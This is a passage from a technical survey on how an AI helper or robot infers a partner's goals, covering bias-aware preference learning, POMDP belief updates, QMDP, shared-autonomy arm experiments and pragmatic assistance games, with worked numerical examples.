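Its slope at x = 0 is (3β_b − β_c)/2, so the best x is positive only if β_c is more than three times β_b. If β is constant, the best x has the sign that most of the choices favor, and the value of β affects only the scale.

The experiments used two sets of questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy. BRU has 205 questions on 8 biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 usable cases on 29. Horter and colleagues turned each question into a choice between a correct response and a biased one, then simulated annotators who usually preferred the biased one. After training on CogBias, the language model chose the correct response this often:

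| Correct to biased labels | Constant β = 1 | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same language model scored 42.4% before this training. With three biased labels for each correct one, constant β values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did about as badly as 1, as expected from the loss function. On BRU, the model trained with the adjusted β scored 49.2%, and those trained with a constant β scored about 10%. The adjusted version beat the untrained model by 8.3 percentage points, but the difference was not significant with only 21 test questions. Training on CogBias with the adjusted β did not significantly change performance on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

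These results depend heavily on the judge. For the 21 kinds of bias in CogBias where the judge identified the biased response more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with β = 1. For the four kinds where it did little better than chance, accuracy rose by at most one point. The results also relied on 20 labelled examples of each bias, which the researchers used to reverse the judge's scores where it was consistently wrong.

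With that correction, the judge identified the biased response in 82.2% of CogBias pairs, and the stronger judge used for BRU did so in 98%. The unbiased response is the correct one in these datasets, so choosing whichever response the judge rated less biased would have been right more often than the trained models were when biased labels outnumbered unbiased ones three to one. The experiments show that a good judge can protect a reward model from bad labels, but they don't show that the human labels contributed anything the judge lacked.

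The annotators' biases were also simulated, and real people's errors may be less regular and harder to spot. Because β stays between 0 and 1, the method can give a biased choice less weight but cannot count it as evidence for the opposite preference, which would take a negative coefficient. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model decide which stated preferences to discount risks paternalism. The model's judgments can be checked against known correct answers in their datasets, but a choice between two holiday plans has no correct answer, and the model might wrongly label an unusual taste as a bias.

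## Updating the belief and acting on it during the task

A helper can seldom wait for a complete trajectory, so it has to revise its belief after each of the partner's actions and choose its own actions as the task goes on. These choices depend on the belief and on how bad a mistaken attempt to help would be.

### The helper's problem as a POMDP

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state. It receives observations that depend on the hidden part, keeps a belief about it, and chooses actions based on that belief. For a helper, the hidden part is the partner's reward θ and the observations are the partner's actions.

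In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) call this special case a hidden-goal MDP. The partner starts each episode with a goal drawn from some distribution and keeps it until the end. The partner and helper take turns, one action each, and the helper may do nothing on its turn. They share a reward that depends on the goal, but only the partner knows the goal. The helper has a model of the partner's policy, π(a | s, θ), which need not be optimal.

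The standard POMDP belief update has two parts. It carries the old belief forward, allowing for changes in the hidden state, and then weights each possibility by the probability of the new observation:

b′(θ′) ∝ π(a | s, θ′) × Σ_θ P(θ′ | θ) b(θ)

Since the partner's reward stays the same during the episode, P(θ′ | θ) is 1 when θ′ = θ and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore reduces to a single term, which leaves

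b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π(a | s, θ)

The update omits the probability of the next world state because it is the same for every θ and cancels, as it did for complete trajectories. Repeating the update after every action multiplies the prior by all the action probabilities, so a helper that updates step by step ends with the same belief as one that applies Bayes' rule once at the end.

The helper's own actions don't change its belief, because the helper chose them and they give no information about θ, but they do change the state in which the partner acts next. If the helper opens a door and the partner walks through it, the partner may want something on the other side or may just be using the door because it is open, and π has to specify how likely each is. In an experiment by Fern and colleagues, some people kept to a fixed path whichever doors the helper opened, while others were more flexible.

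### Scoring an unfinished trajectory

A softmax over single actions supplies π(a | s, θ) directly. With a softmax over whole trajectories, the helper adds up the probabilities of all the ways to finish the route:

P(τ so far | θ) = Σ exp(β R(τ; θ)) / Z(θ)

where the sum runs over the complete trajectories that begin with what the partner has done so far, and Z(θ) still covers every trajectory.

In the two-item example, suppose the partner has reached A but has neither stopped nor gone on to B. Two routes begin this way, "fetch A" and "fetch A then B". At β = 1 with equal priors, the calculation is:

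| Hypothesis | Sum over the two completions | Z(θ) | Likelihood so far | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wants A | 7.389 + 2.718 = 10.107 | 10.475 | 0.965 | 0.448 |
| wants B | 0.368 + 2.718 = 3.086 | 10.475 | 0.295 | 0.137 |
| wants both | 7.389 + 54.598 = 61.987 | 69.376 | 0.893 | 0.415 |

Reaching A is evidence against "wants B" but barely separates the other two hypotheses. If the partner then stops, the helper multiplies each belief by the share of the sum that belongs to "fetch A" and normalizes. That share is 0.731 under "wants A" and 0.119 under each of the others, so the beliefs become 0.833, 0.041 and 0.126, the same as those computed from the complete trajectory.

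For a moving hand or robot arm, the sum becomes an integral over all the paths from the current position to the goal. Pellegrinelli, Admoni and colleagues, in *Human-Robot Shared Workspace Collaboration via Hindsight Optimization*, write the likelihood of a partial path from p₀ to p, for a partner heading to goal g, as

P(path so far | g) = exp(−C(path so far)) × ∫ exp(−C(p → g)) / ∫ exp(−C(p₀ → g))

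where C is the cost of a path and each integral covers every path between its two points. These integrals are usually intractable, so they keep only the cheapest path in each, which gives

P(path so far | g) ≈ exp(−[C(path so far) + C\*(p → g) − C\*(p₀ → g)])

with C\* for the lowest cost. The bracket is the length of the detour, meaning how much longer the trip will be than if the partner had gone straight to g. Suppose a hand starts 30 cm from each of two boxes and moves 10 cm, which leaves it 21 cm from one box and 26 cm from the other. The detours are 1 cm and 6 cm. If each centimetre counts as one unit of cost, the evidence for the nearer box is e⁵, or 148 to 1. If a centimetre counts as 0.2 units, the evidence is only 2.7 to 1, so the choice of units sets the assumed noise here as well.

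Keeping only the best completion has the same drawbacks as replacing Z(θ) with its maximum. In the two-item example, after the partner reaches A, it changes the belief from (0.448, 0.137, 0.415) to (0.422, 0.155, 0.422).

A system that scores positions can also treat its own movements as the partner's. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes this problem for shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot adds motion of its own. Many methods use only the arm's starting and current positions. Suppose the robot gives goal A a probability of 0.6 and moves twice towards A while the person leaves the joystick alone. If it treats each movement as the person's, and as three times as likely under A as under any other goal, its belief in A rises to 0.93 with no input from the person. Javdani and colleagues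 prevent this by multiplying only the probabilities of the person's joystick inputs, each calculated at the position where the person gave it.

### The helper's threshold

Now let the partner fetch A and stop, and give the helper one last chance to bring B. The helper's own effort is free. If the partner wants B, bringing it gains 3. If not, someone has to put it back, which costs 1. With p as the probability that the partner wants B, the expected gain is

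3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1

so bringing B pays when p exceeds 0.25. The threshold comes entirely from the costs and benefits of helping. The observation model determines which side of it the belief falls on, and assumptions that look like technical details can reverse the decision:

| Observation model | p | Expected gain | Bring B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| softmax, β = 1 | 0.167 | −0.33 | no |
| softmax, β = 0.2 | 0.551 | 1.20 | yes |
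| softmax, β equally likely to be 0.2, 1 or 5 | 0.237 | −0.05 | no |
| β = 1, normaliser left out | 0.512 | 1.05 | yes |
| β = 1, partner can carry only one item | 0.365 | 0.46 | yes |
| β = 1, ten versions of "fetch A" | 0.458 | 0.83 | yes |
| error rate of 0.1 over three routes | 0.067 | −0.73 | no |

Under the softmax model, the helper stops bringing the item once β rises above about 0.77. A helper that assumes β = 0.7 will therefore bring it and one that assumes β = 0.8 will not, though the 20 calibration trips in the earlier example could not have distinguished those two values. Near the threshold, however, the expected gain is close to zero, so a wrong choice loses little on average. Larger losses come from errors that put p far from its correct value, such as leaving out the normaliser.

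A helper that works with the same partner repeatedly can correct its model from experience. Fern and colleagues start from a softmax and treat it as if it were a record of α₀ earlier actions. If the partner has since been in the same state with the same goal n times and has taken action a on n(a) of them, the new estimate is

π̂(a | s, θ) = [α₀ × P_softmax(a | s, θ) + n(a)] / (α₀ + n)

Suppose α₀ is 10, and on ten earlier trips when the partner wanted both items, they stopped after A five times, perhaps because they like to take a break. The estimated probability of stopping under "wants both" rises from 0.119 to 0.31. If the other probabilities stay the same, p after the next stop after A is 0.306 instead of 0.167, and the helper should now bring B. This method works only if the helper learns the partner's true goal at the end of each episode.

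Asmar and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Collaborative Decision Making Using Action Suggestions*, compared an error-rate model with a softmax in simulated POMDPs. The hidden state in their work is a fact about the environment, and the partner only suggests actions, but the belief update has the same form as in reward inference. The agent computes how probable the suggestion would be in each possible state and adjusts its belief accordingly. In a game of tag against an opponent the agent usually could not see, it scored −10.7 on average without suggestions and −1.7 when it knew the opponent's position. With suggestions from a partner who knew the position, both observation models reached −1.8 when set to give the suggestions strong weight. With less weight on the suggestions, an error-rate model that expected the best suggestion half the time scored −3.6, and a softmax with a coefficient of 1 scored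 −2.4.

The amount of trust mattered more in these simulations than the choice between the two forms. In a second game, where a robot chose which of eight rocks to sample, both forms again earned about the same, 27.4 and 27.5 at their most trusting settings. Following every suggestion earned 28.5 but took 15.3 corrections per game. The error-rate model took only 6.4 and the softmax 7.8, because a corrected belief also improves later decisions. The simulated partner's suggestions were either perfect or completely random. An error-rate model describes that kind of partner well, so the simulations can't show whether the softmax does better when mistakes depend on the stakes.

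### Solving the POMDP exactly

The threshold of 0.25 applies when the helper has one decision to make and can learn nothing more. Usually it can wait, watch or ask. An exact POMDP solution takes all of this into account by giving every belief a value:

V(s, b) = maxₐ { Σ_θ b(θ) R(s, a; θ) + γ E[V(s′, b′)] }

Here a is the helper's action, and the expectation is over the next state and the partner's next action. Because b′ is the belief after observing both, an action can be worth taking just for what it will reveal.

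Let the helper also have the option of asking "Do you want B?" The question costs 0.1, the partner answers truthfully, and a gain that arrives one step later is worth 0.9 times as much. The partner has stopped and will reveal nothing more unless asked. The sensible plans are then:

| Plan | B not wanted | B wanted | Expected value at p = 0.167 |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave B where it is | 0 | 0 | 0 |
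| bring B now | −1 | 3 | −0.33 |
| ask, then bring B if wanted | −0.1 | 2.6 | 0.35 |

Each plan's expected value is a straight line in p, and the exact solution picks the plan with the highest value at the current p. The helper should leave B alone if p is below 0.04, ask if p is between 0.04 and 0.69, and bring B without asking above that. Many POMDP solvers store their solutions as a list of plans, with each plan's value under every hypothesis.

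Being able to ask also makes the helper less sensitive to its observation model. Without that option, the helper made opposite decisions at β = 1 and β = 0.2, but both beliefs now fall in the range where it should ask. A model that is much too confident can still lead the helper to leave without asking, as happens at β = 2, where p is 0.022.

Exact solutions are rarely feasible in larger problems. In *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, Fern and Tadepalli showed that choosing the optimal help when the partner's goal is hidden is PSPACE-complete over a finite horizon, even when every action has only one possible outcome. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with memory that grows at most polynomially with problem size, and PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in that class. Solving general POMDPs over a finite horizon is also PSPACE-complete, so the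 worst case is no easier when only the partner's goal is hidden.

However, Fern and colleagues' proof relies on an unusual partner, whose actions are random and reveal almost nothing about the goal until the episode is over. Real partners mostly move towards what they want, so the helper learns about the goal just by watching them, and much simpler planning methods may work.

### Acting on the likeliest goal

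The simplest method is to pick the most probable hypothesis and help as if it were true, often only after its probability passes a threshold. Roboticists call this predict-then-act. It requires planning for only one goal and works well if the partner's goal becomes clear early.

A helper that predicts what its partner wants and then acts on that prediction ignores what the other hypotheses have in common. At β = 0.2, "wants A" is still the most likely hypothesis after the partner fetches A and stops, with probability 0.449, so the helper leaves B behind. But the other two hypotheses both make B worth bringing, and together they are more probable than "wants A". By leaving B behind, the helper gives up an expected gain of 1.20. A confidence threshold doesn't fix this, because no single hypothesis would pass it and the helper would again do nothing.

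### Averaging over the belief

QMDP, also called hindsight optimisation, scores each action under every hypothesis and averages the scores:

Q(b, a) = Σ_θ b(θ) Q_θ(s, a)

Q_θ(s, a) is the expected return if the helper takes action a in state s and then helps optimally, knowing that the partner's reward is θ. Computing it requires solving one ordinary MDP for each hypothesis, without planning over beliefs.

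The average can favour a useful action long before the helper knows the goal. If a robot arm is holding a fork above a plate with three pieces of food, the fork has to point down and move towards the plate whichever piece the person wants, so these movements score well under all three hypotheses and therefore on average. If the arm is midway between two objects, moving towards one takes it away from the other, and with equal beliefs the scores cancel. Javdani and colleagues illustrate both cases. When the hand is directly between two goals, the assistance starts at zero and grows linearly with the difference between their probabilities. When moving forward helps with both goals, the robot makes progress even if the probabilities are equal.

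QMDP's weakness is that it computes each Q_θ as if all uncertainty will disappear after the current action. The resulting value is never lower than the true one, because a helper that learns θ can choose the best plan for each hypothesis, while a real helper has to choose one plan for all of them. The assumption also leaves a helper using QMDP with no reason to give up reward to gain information.

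In the example with the question, QMDP gives waiting one step a value of 0.9 × 3p, or 0.45 at p = 0.167, because it assumes the helper will know by then whether to bring B. Asking takes the same step and carries a penalty of 0.1, so its value is 0.35, and it always loses to waiting. But the partner has stopped and will give no further clues, so the helper repeats the same calculation at every step and waits indefinitely. QMDP also makes the helper too reluctant to act, since it brings B only when 4p − 1 exceeds 2.7p, which requires a p of at least 0.77. At β = 0.2, p is 0.551 and bringing B is worth 1.20, but the helper would wait even if it could not ask.

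Fern and colleagues reduce the problem by searching a few steps ahead, tracking how the helper's belief would actually change, and using QMDP only at the end of the search. Here, with a one-step or two-step search, the helper still prefers to wait because the optimistic value at the end is only slightly discounted. With three steps, the value of waiting falls to 0.33 and the helper asks. Computation grows exponentially with search depth, so a helper that has to respond quickly cannot look far ahead.

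Researchers who use QMDP for robots argue that a robot seldom needs to gather information on purpose, because the person keeps moving the joystick and each input is evidence of their goal. According to Javdani and colleagues, a robot that tried to learn as much as possible would move the arm to places where the person's inputs would differ most between goals, which would be annoying. The first argument depends on the partner continuing to act, so it fails when the partner has stopped or is waiting for the robot.

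### A guarantee and a test with doors

Fern and colleagues prove that a greedy helper does well on some tasks. Their helper offers one action at each step, such as a shortcut to a folder. The partner accepts the offer if the action is good for their goal and otherwise ignores it without penalty. The helper keeps a list of the goals that are still possible and offers the action that is acceptable for the largest share of them, weighted by the prior.

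Each refusal removes at least half the remaining weight. If the offered action was acceptable for goals with half the weight or more, the refusal rules out all of those goals. Otherwise, the action the partner took instead also fits goals with less than half the weight, because the helper offered the most widely acceptable action, and only the goals that fit the partner's action remain. A partner with goal g therefore refuses at most −log₂ P(g) offers. With 1,000 equally likely folders, the partner refuses at most nine offers, however many steps the task takes. The expected number of refusals is at most the entropy of the prior over goals.

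The guarantee holds only if the partner never takes an action that is unacceptable for their goal. As under strict optimality, a single mistake can remove the true goal from the list. The guarantee also assumes that wrong offers are harmless, so it has no equivalent of the 0.25 threshold.

Fern and colleagues tested QMDP-like methods on a task of this type. Twelve graduate students moved through a 7 × 7 grid to collect an object. Each time they moved to another cell, they had to open a door, which counted as one action. After each move, the helper could open one door for them. One version of the helper estimated the value of opening a door by simulating what the person would do afterwards without help. It reduced the number of actions by 55% compared with an optimal person working alone. A faster version with a fixed model of the person reduced it by 51%. Opening doors at random would have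 reduced it by 25%, and a helper that knew the goal would have reduced it by 78%. The reduction could not reach 100% because the person always had to open the first door.

Searching further ahead helped moderately. In simulations, savings rose from 54% without search to 62% with the deepest search, while the time per decision rose from 0.03 to 2.6 seconds. The search predicted the simulated people using the same policies they followed, so it would probably help less with an imperfect model of a real person.

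### Shared control of a robot arm

Javdani and colleagues applied hindsight optimisation to a robot arm that people steered with joysticks. The robot computed its belief from the soft-value model of action probabilities, with an approximation for continuous movement. The cost per time step was a constant α when the hand was more than a distance δ from its target, and was proportional to the distance when the hand was closer. Because the softmax had no separate β, α also set how strongly each joystick input moved the belief.

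The robot planned as if the person would stop giving input and it would have to finish the job alone. This assumption contradicts the model it used for inference, in which the person keeps steering towards the goal. But the assumption made the values simple enough to recompute 50 times a second, and it kept errors in the model of the person out of the planning step.

In the 2015 study, ten people with robotics experience used the arm to grasp a canteen, a block and a cup. They grasped each object once with hindsight optimisation and once with blending, which predicts the most likely goal and mixes the person's input with the robot's plan for that goal. The robot's share depended on how close the hand was to the nearest target, so the person got little or no help at the start. With hindsight optimisation, people finished faster (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021).

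Participants leaned towards blending, with an average preference of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (hindsight optimisation), although with ten people this was not significantly different from neutral. They felt significantly less in control with hindsight optimisation. Some of those who preferred blending had often steered against the robot, apparently because they wanted a different route to the object. The cost function counted only the distance to the object, so the robot could infer the goal correctly and still help in a way the person disliked.

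Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, followed this with a harder task. Participants positioned a fork above one of three bites of food, using a joystick that controlled two of the arm's six directions of movement at a time and a button that switched between three modes. The researchers recruited 23 able-bodied people and analysed data from 22. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods: steering without help, blending, hindsight optimisation, and full autonomy, in which the robot chose the bite.

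Hindsight optimisation was faster than blending and unassisted steering (p < 0.001 for both) and required less joystick movement and fewer mode switches. People also picked up the intended bite more often with hindsight optimisation than with unassisted steering (p = 0.021) or blending (p = 0.0498). Full autonomy was the fastest method, but it did not account for which bite the person wanted. This time people ranked hindsight optimisation above blending (p = 0.006).

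Timing explains much of the difference. The hardest part was turning the fork to point down, which came at the beginning, before the robot could tell which bite the person wanted. Blending took an average of 29.4 seconds to reach the confidence level at which it starts helping, whereas the whole task took an average of 18.5 seconds with hindsight optimisation. Blending gave no help for 69% of the time. In the grasping task, by contrast, people could easily steer the hand close to an object, and blending would then turn the hand for them.

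The feeding study also showed a limit of the hypothesis set. The camera's estimate of a bite's position was sometimes slightly off, and the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. Every hypothesis placed the target at one of the detected positions, so the robot could not infer from any steering that the food was, say, a centimetre to the left. Some people managed to correct the position anyway.

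### Working beside a robot

A robot can use the same method to keep out of a partner's way. Pellegrinelli and colleagues had 28 people wrap gifts opposite a two-armed robot, with four boxes on a table between them. The person had to tie a ribbon around each box and the robot had to stamp it, and they could not easily work on the same box at once.

The robot inferred which box the person was reaching for from the movement of their arm. Under each hypothesis, the robot's cost was the cost of reaching the nearest box that the person was not using. If the person was equally likely to want box 1 or box 2, the robot could start towards box 3 or box 4 without knowing which box the person wanted. Each participant worked with this robot, a predict-then-act version, and one that stamped the boxes in a fixed random order. The predict-then-act version waited until one box had a probability of 50%, chose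 a different box, and stopped watching the person until it had finished stamping.

The researchers excluded two people who did not follow instructions, and five more from the distance measurements because the tracking failed. They counted a collision whenever the robot's hand came within 8 cm of the person's.

| Measure | Fixed order | Predict-then-act | Hindsight optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
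| Participants with a collision, of 26 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Robot's time to finish | 46.4 s | 56.7 s | 64.6 s |
| Time until both had finished | 58.6 s | 60.6 s | 65.9 s |

With hindsight optimisation, people spent significantly less time in collision than with predict-then-act (0% of the trial compared with 0.44%). They also spent less time waiting for the robot than with the fixed order (0.46 seconds compared with 1.62). Their ratings did not differ significantly between methods, but collisions lowered the ratings whichever method the robot used.

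This caution made the robot slower. The original paper found no significant difference in total time between hindsight optimisation and predict-then-act. The 2017 paper by Javdani and colleagues analysed the same data with a less conservative statistical correction and found hindsight optimisation significantly slower than both alternatives (p = 0.032 against predict-then-act). The averages are the same in both papers. The person usually finished before the robot, so the robot's slower movement largely determined the total time.

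The study does not isolate the effect of averaging over the belief. The hindsight robot kept watching the person and adjusted its movement continuously, while the predict-then-act robot committed to a box and ignored what happened next. The two robots also used different motion planners. A predict-then-act robot that kept updating its prediction might have avoided most of the collisions too, and a hindsight robot with a better motion planner might have finished sooner.

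### Dividing the work among teammates

An agent on a team may know the overall goal but be unsure who is doing which part. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Too Many Cooks*, treat this as inference over divisions of labour. Their agents work in a small simulated kitchen, where they must chop ingredients, plate them and deliver them without blocking each other. Each hypothesis assigns every agent a sub-task, and two agents may have the same one. In their method, Bayesian Delegation, each agent has its own belief over these assignments, so the team needs no leader or messages.

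The posterior probability of an assignment is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of everyone's actions under it. The action probabilities assume that each agent follows a softmax over the values for its assigned sub-task. The prior favours assignments that the team can complete quickly. Each agent then takes the most probable assignment, plans its own part, and repeats the process on the next step.

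Suppose you and another cook need a chopped tomato and a plate. You give a prior of 0.35 to each way of splitting the tasks and 0.15 to each case in which you both do the same one. The other cook steps towards the tomato. A step in the wrong direction loses 2, because they would have to undo it, so at β = 1 the step has a probability of 0.88 if the tomato is their job and 0.12 if it isn't. The probability that they take the tomato and you take the plate rises from 0.35 to 0.62. The next most probable assignment, at 0.26, is that you both take the tomato. The step is equally probable whichever task they expect you to do, so only the prior separates these two assignments.

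Like predict-then-act, Bayesian Delegation acts on one hypothesis at a time, but it re-evaluates that hypothesis after every step and can quickly abandon a bad guess. Wu and colleagues report that teams of these agents outperformed teams using the other algorithms tested, and that the agents could also work with teammates of other types. In a behavioural experiment, the model's inferences about the cooks' intentions resembled those of people who watched the cooks. The experiment did not test how well the agents would work with a human cook.

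### Partners who follow a mistaken plan

All the softmax models in this section treat each mistake as independent of the others. But people also form bad plans and carry them out faithfully. Someone who wrongly thinks a corridor leads to the exit will walk all the way down it, and every step is a mistake for the same reason.

A softmax over actions greatly overstates the evidence when a partner follows a mistaken plan. Suppose a partner wants A but walks five steps down a dead-end corridor where B happens to be. Each step reduces the partner's total reward by 1, and undoing it will take off another 1, so at β = 1 the step is e², or about 7.4, times as likely under B as under A. After five steps, the evidence for B is e¹⁰, about 22,000 to 1. Suppose instead that the helper knows a partner who wants A would make this planning mistake one time in five and then follow the plan to the end. The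 likelihood of the five steps is then 0.2 under A and at most 1 under B, so the evidence for B is at most 5 to 1. When the partner turns round at the end of the corridor, a helper that allows for planning mistakes can easily revise its belief.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) builds an observation model on this idea. The partner searches for a plan but stops after examining a limited, randomly varying number of possibilities. If the search has not reached the goal by then, the partner follows the most promising partial plan to its end and plans again from there. The search is also slightly random, so the same partner may make different plans for the same goal.

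To infer the goal, the observer has to consider plans it cannot see. The algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a collection of guesses called particles, each consisting of a possible goal and the plan the partner might be following towards it. It works as follows:

1. Draw a goal for each particle from the prior.
2. When the partner is about to move, check whether each particle's plan covers the current state. If a plan has run out, draw a new search limit and run the partner's search again to extend it.
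3. Observe what the partner does, and give more weight to the particles whose plans predicted it.
4. If a few particles have nearly all the weight, copy those and drop the others. Then change some of the goals and plans at random, accepting or rejecting each change in a way that preserves the correct probabilities, so that the collection does not lose a hypothesis for good.
5. Take the total weight of the particles with a given goal as the belief in that goal, and return to step 2.

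The algorithm plans only as far as the partner has moved, which saves a lot of computation. The softmax baseline, a form of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, needs action values for every goal. These take a lot of computation when the task has many objects and the partner receives no reward until the end.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the two approaches on several planning domains, including the block-spelling task of Ramírez and Geffner and a maze with locked doors, keys and gems. They report that their method outperformed the softmax baselines and inferred goals accurately even when the agent failed or had to backtrack. But they generated the imperfect trajectories with the same kind of limited planner that their algorithm assumes. The comparison therefore shows how much an observer gains from the right model of planning mistakes, but not whether people's mistakes resemble those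 of a search that stops early. A helper with the wrong model may treat a detour as a planning mistake when it actually revealed a change of goal.

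## Reading a partner who acts to inform

The observation models so far assume that the partner acts only to get the task done. A partner who knows a helper is watching may also choose actions to reveal their reward function, so the same behaviour can support a different conclusion about it.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) illustrates this with a person who shows a robot how to reach a goal. Two equally long paths lead there, one across grass and the other along a pavement. The robot knows that walking on the pavement is allowed and assigns a probability of 1/2 to the grass being allowed too. The person then takes the pavement. A person who only wants to reach the goal would do this half the time if the grass were allowed and always if it were not, so the probability that the grass is allowed falls to 1/3. A person who wanted to teach the robot would have crossed the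 grass if it were allowed, so if the robot knows that the person is teaching, the probability falls to nearly zero.

A literal model assumes that the partner acts only to do the task, and a pragmatic model assumes that the partner also acts to inform the observer. The pragmatic model needs an extra input, because what is worth showing depends on what the helper already believes. The partner's policy is therefore π(a | s, b, θ), and the belief update becomes

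b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) π(a | s, b, θ)

To score a whole trajectory, the helper now has to work out its own belief at every step. The partner also has to know that belief, at least roughly.

### Assistance games

An assistance game models this situation as a two-player problem. In the version that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use, the human acts first at each step, and the robot sees the action before choosing its own. Both players know the robot's prior and receive the same reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), but only the human knows θ. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected return.

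Researchers first studied these games as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Unlike in the hidden-goal MDPs of Fern and colleagues, the partner's policy is not fixed. The human's best action depends on how the robot will interpret it, and the robot's best interpretation depends on how the human chooses actions.

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) looked for a pair of policies that fit each other, one for a human who acts to teach and one for a robot that expects the human's actions to teach it. It drew on evidence that people learn more, and faster, from each other's actions when they teach and interpret this way.

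### Building the model in four levels

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac start with a human who ignores the robot and add one level of reasoning at a time. The robot that acts in the real world is at the fourth level and simulates the other three.

1. The task-only human chooses as if working alone. Q₀(s, a; θ) is the best return available after action a without any help:

   P₀(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β_H Q₀(s, a; θ))

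2. The literal robot assumes a task-only human. It updates its belief and then picks a response by softmax, with its own coefficient β_R:

   b₁(θ | a) ∝ P₀(a | s, θ) b(θ)

   P₁(a_R | a) ∝ exp(β_R Σ_θ b₁(θ | a) Q(s, a, a_R; θ))

Here Q is the return the pair would earn if the robot knew θ from the next step on. QMDP makes the same simplification.

3. The teaching human predicts the literal robot's response and values each action by what the two of them will achieve:

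   Q₂(s, b, a; θ) = Σ_{a_R} P₁(a_R | a) Q(s, a, a_R; θ)

   P₂(a | s, b, θ) ∝ exp(β_H Q₂(s, b, a; θ))

4. The pragmatic robot assumes a teaching human, and chooses the response with the highest expected value under the resulting belief:

   b₃(θ | a) ∝ P₂(a | s, b, θ) b(θ)

The two robots use the same rule to update their beliefs and differ only in the likelihood.

### The block-building example

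A human and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks. Two blocks are in place, one on top of the other, and each player will add one more. The human wants either the squat shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or the tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correct block adds 1 to the reward and each incorrect block subtracts 1. Equivalent placements again count as one action, so each player has two options, "side" and "top".

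Let b be the robot's prior probability for the squat shape, and suppose the human places a block at the side. As β_H grows, a task-only human who wants the squat shape becomes certain to do this. One who wants the tall shape does it half the time at any β_H, because both moves are equally good. The literal robot's belief in the squat shape therefore approaches

b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

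and never exceeds it. With b = 0.2, the limit is 1/3. The robot considers the tall shape more likely, puts its own block on top, and builds the wrong thing if the human wanted the squat shape.

The human cannot prevent this by putting their block on top instead, because the robot would take that as proof of the tall shape and add the side block that completes it. The limit reaches 1/2 only when 4b = 1 + b, which gives b = 1/3. Whenever b is below 1/3, the literal robot therefore builds the tall shape whatever the human does.

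More generally, suppose an action is one of k best actions under one goal and one of m under another. As the assumed β increases, the belief in the first goal approaches mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). A higher β cannot remove this limit, because even a perfectly rational human could take the action under either goal.

The teaching human compares the two moves by how the literal robot would respond. Let x be the probability that the robot answers "side" with "side", and y the probability that it answers "top" with "top". The values of the human's moves are:

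| Human's goal | Value of "side" | Value of "top" |
|---|---|---|
| squat | 2x | −2y |
| tall | 2(1 − x) | 2(1 − y) |

For the squat shape, "side" is always better. A teaching human who wants the tall shape should choose "top" if x is greater than y. This condition holds because the literal robot still gives the squat shape some probability after "side" but none after "top", so after "side" it is more likely to make the response that would spoil the tall shape. As β_H grows, the probability that the human chooses "side" tends to 1 under the squat shape and 0 under the tall one, and the pragmatic robot's belief in the squat shape after "side" tends to 1.

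With b = 0.2 and β_R = 1, x is 0.339 and y is 0.119. (These values use the literal robot's limiting beliefs, as Lazarski and Fernández Fisac do.) The beliefs in the squat shape after the human plays "side" are:

| β_H | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.333 | 0.713 |
| 10 | 0.333 | 0.954 |

The pragmatic robot's advantage depends on the human teacher imagining a literal robot that sometimes errs. If that imagined robot always chose its best response, x and y would both be zero when b is below 1/3. The human would then expect the tall shape after either move and have no reason to prefer one, so the pragmatic robot's belief would stay at 0.2. The advantage nearly disappears even if the imagined robot errs only rarely, since with β_R = 10 and β_H = 10 the belief after "side" is only 0.204. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that β_H has to grow exponentially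 with β_R for the belief to approach 1 in this range of priors. Their result therefore holds for a very rational human who thinks the robot is noticeably less rational.

### Conditions for solving the game in one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning solves the whole game optimally, however long it lasts, if two conditions hold in the current state and for the current prior. First, no action may be best for the teaching human under two different goals, so that every goal has its own signal. Second, after any of these signals, the pair must still be able to get as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

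In the proof, the signal makes the pragmatic robot certain of the goal, so it responds as a fully informed robot would. Because signalling doesn't reduce the return, the pair achieves the full-information return, which no pair of policies can exceed. The theorem applies in the limit as both players become fully rational, provided the human's coefficient grows fast enough.

The blocks example satisfies both conditions because "side" signals the squat shape, "top" signals the tall one, and either move can still lead to the maximum return of 2. The accompanying algorithm checks the conditions for every combination of goal, human action and robot action. If one action is the best signal for two goals, or if signaling lowers the return that can still be achieved, the algorithm reports that the theorem does not apply. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave those cases to future work.

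They validate the method by computing both robots' beliefs for a range of priors and coefficients. No people took part, so the results confirm the mathematics but do not show that anyone would put a block on top to signal the tall shape.

### How people demonstrate when they teach

People do change their behaviour when they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who performed a task with people who performed it for a learner. Their model of "doing" is the softmax over Q\*. A learner who assumes it reaches a literal belief b_L(θ | τ), and a person who is "showing" chooses trajectories by that belief:

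P_show(τ | θ) = b_L(θ | τ)^α / Σ_τ′ b_L(θ | τ′)^α

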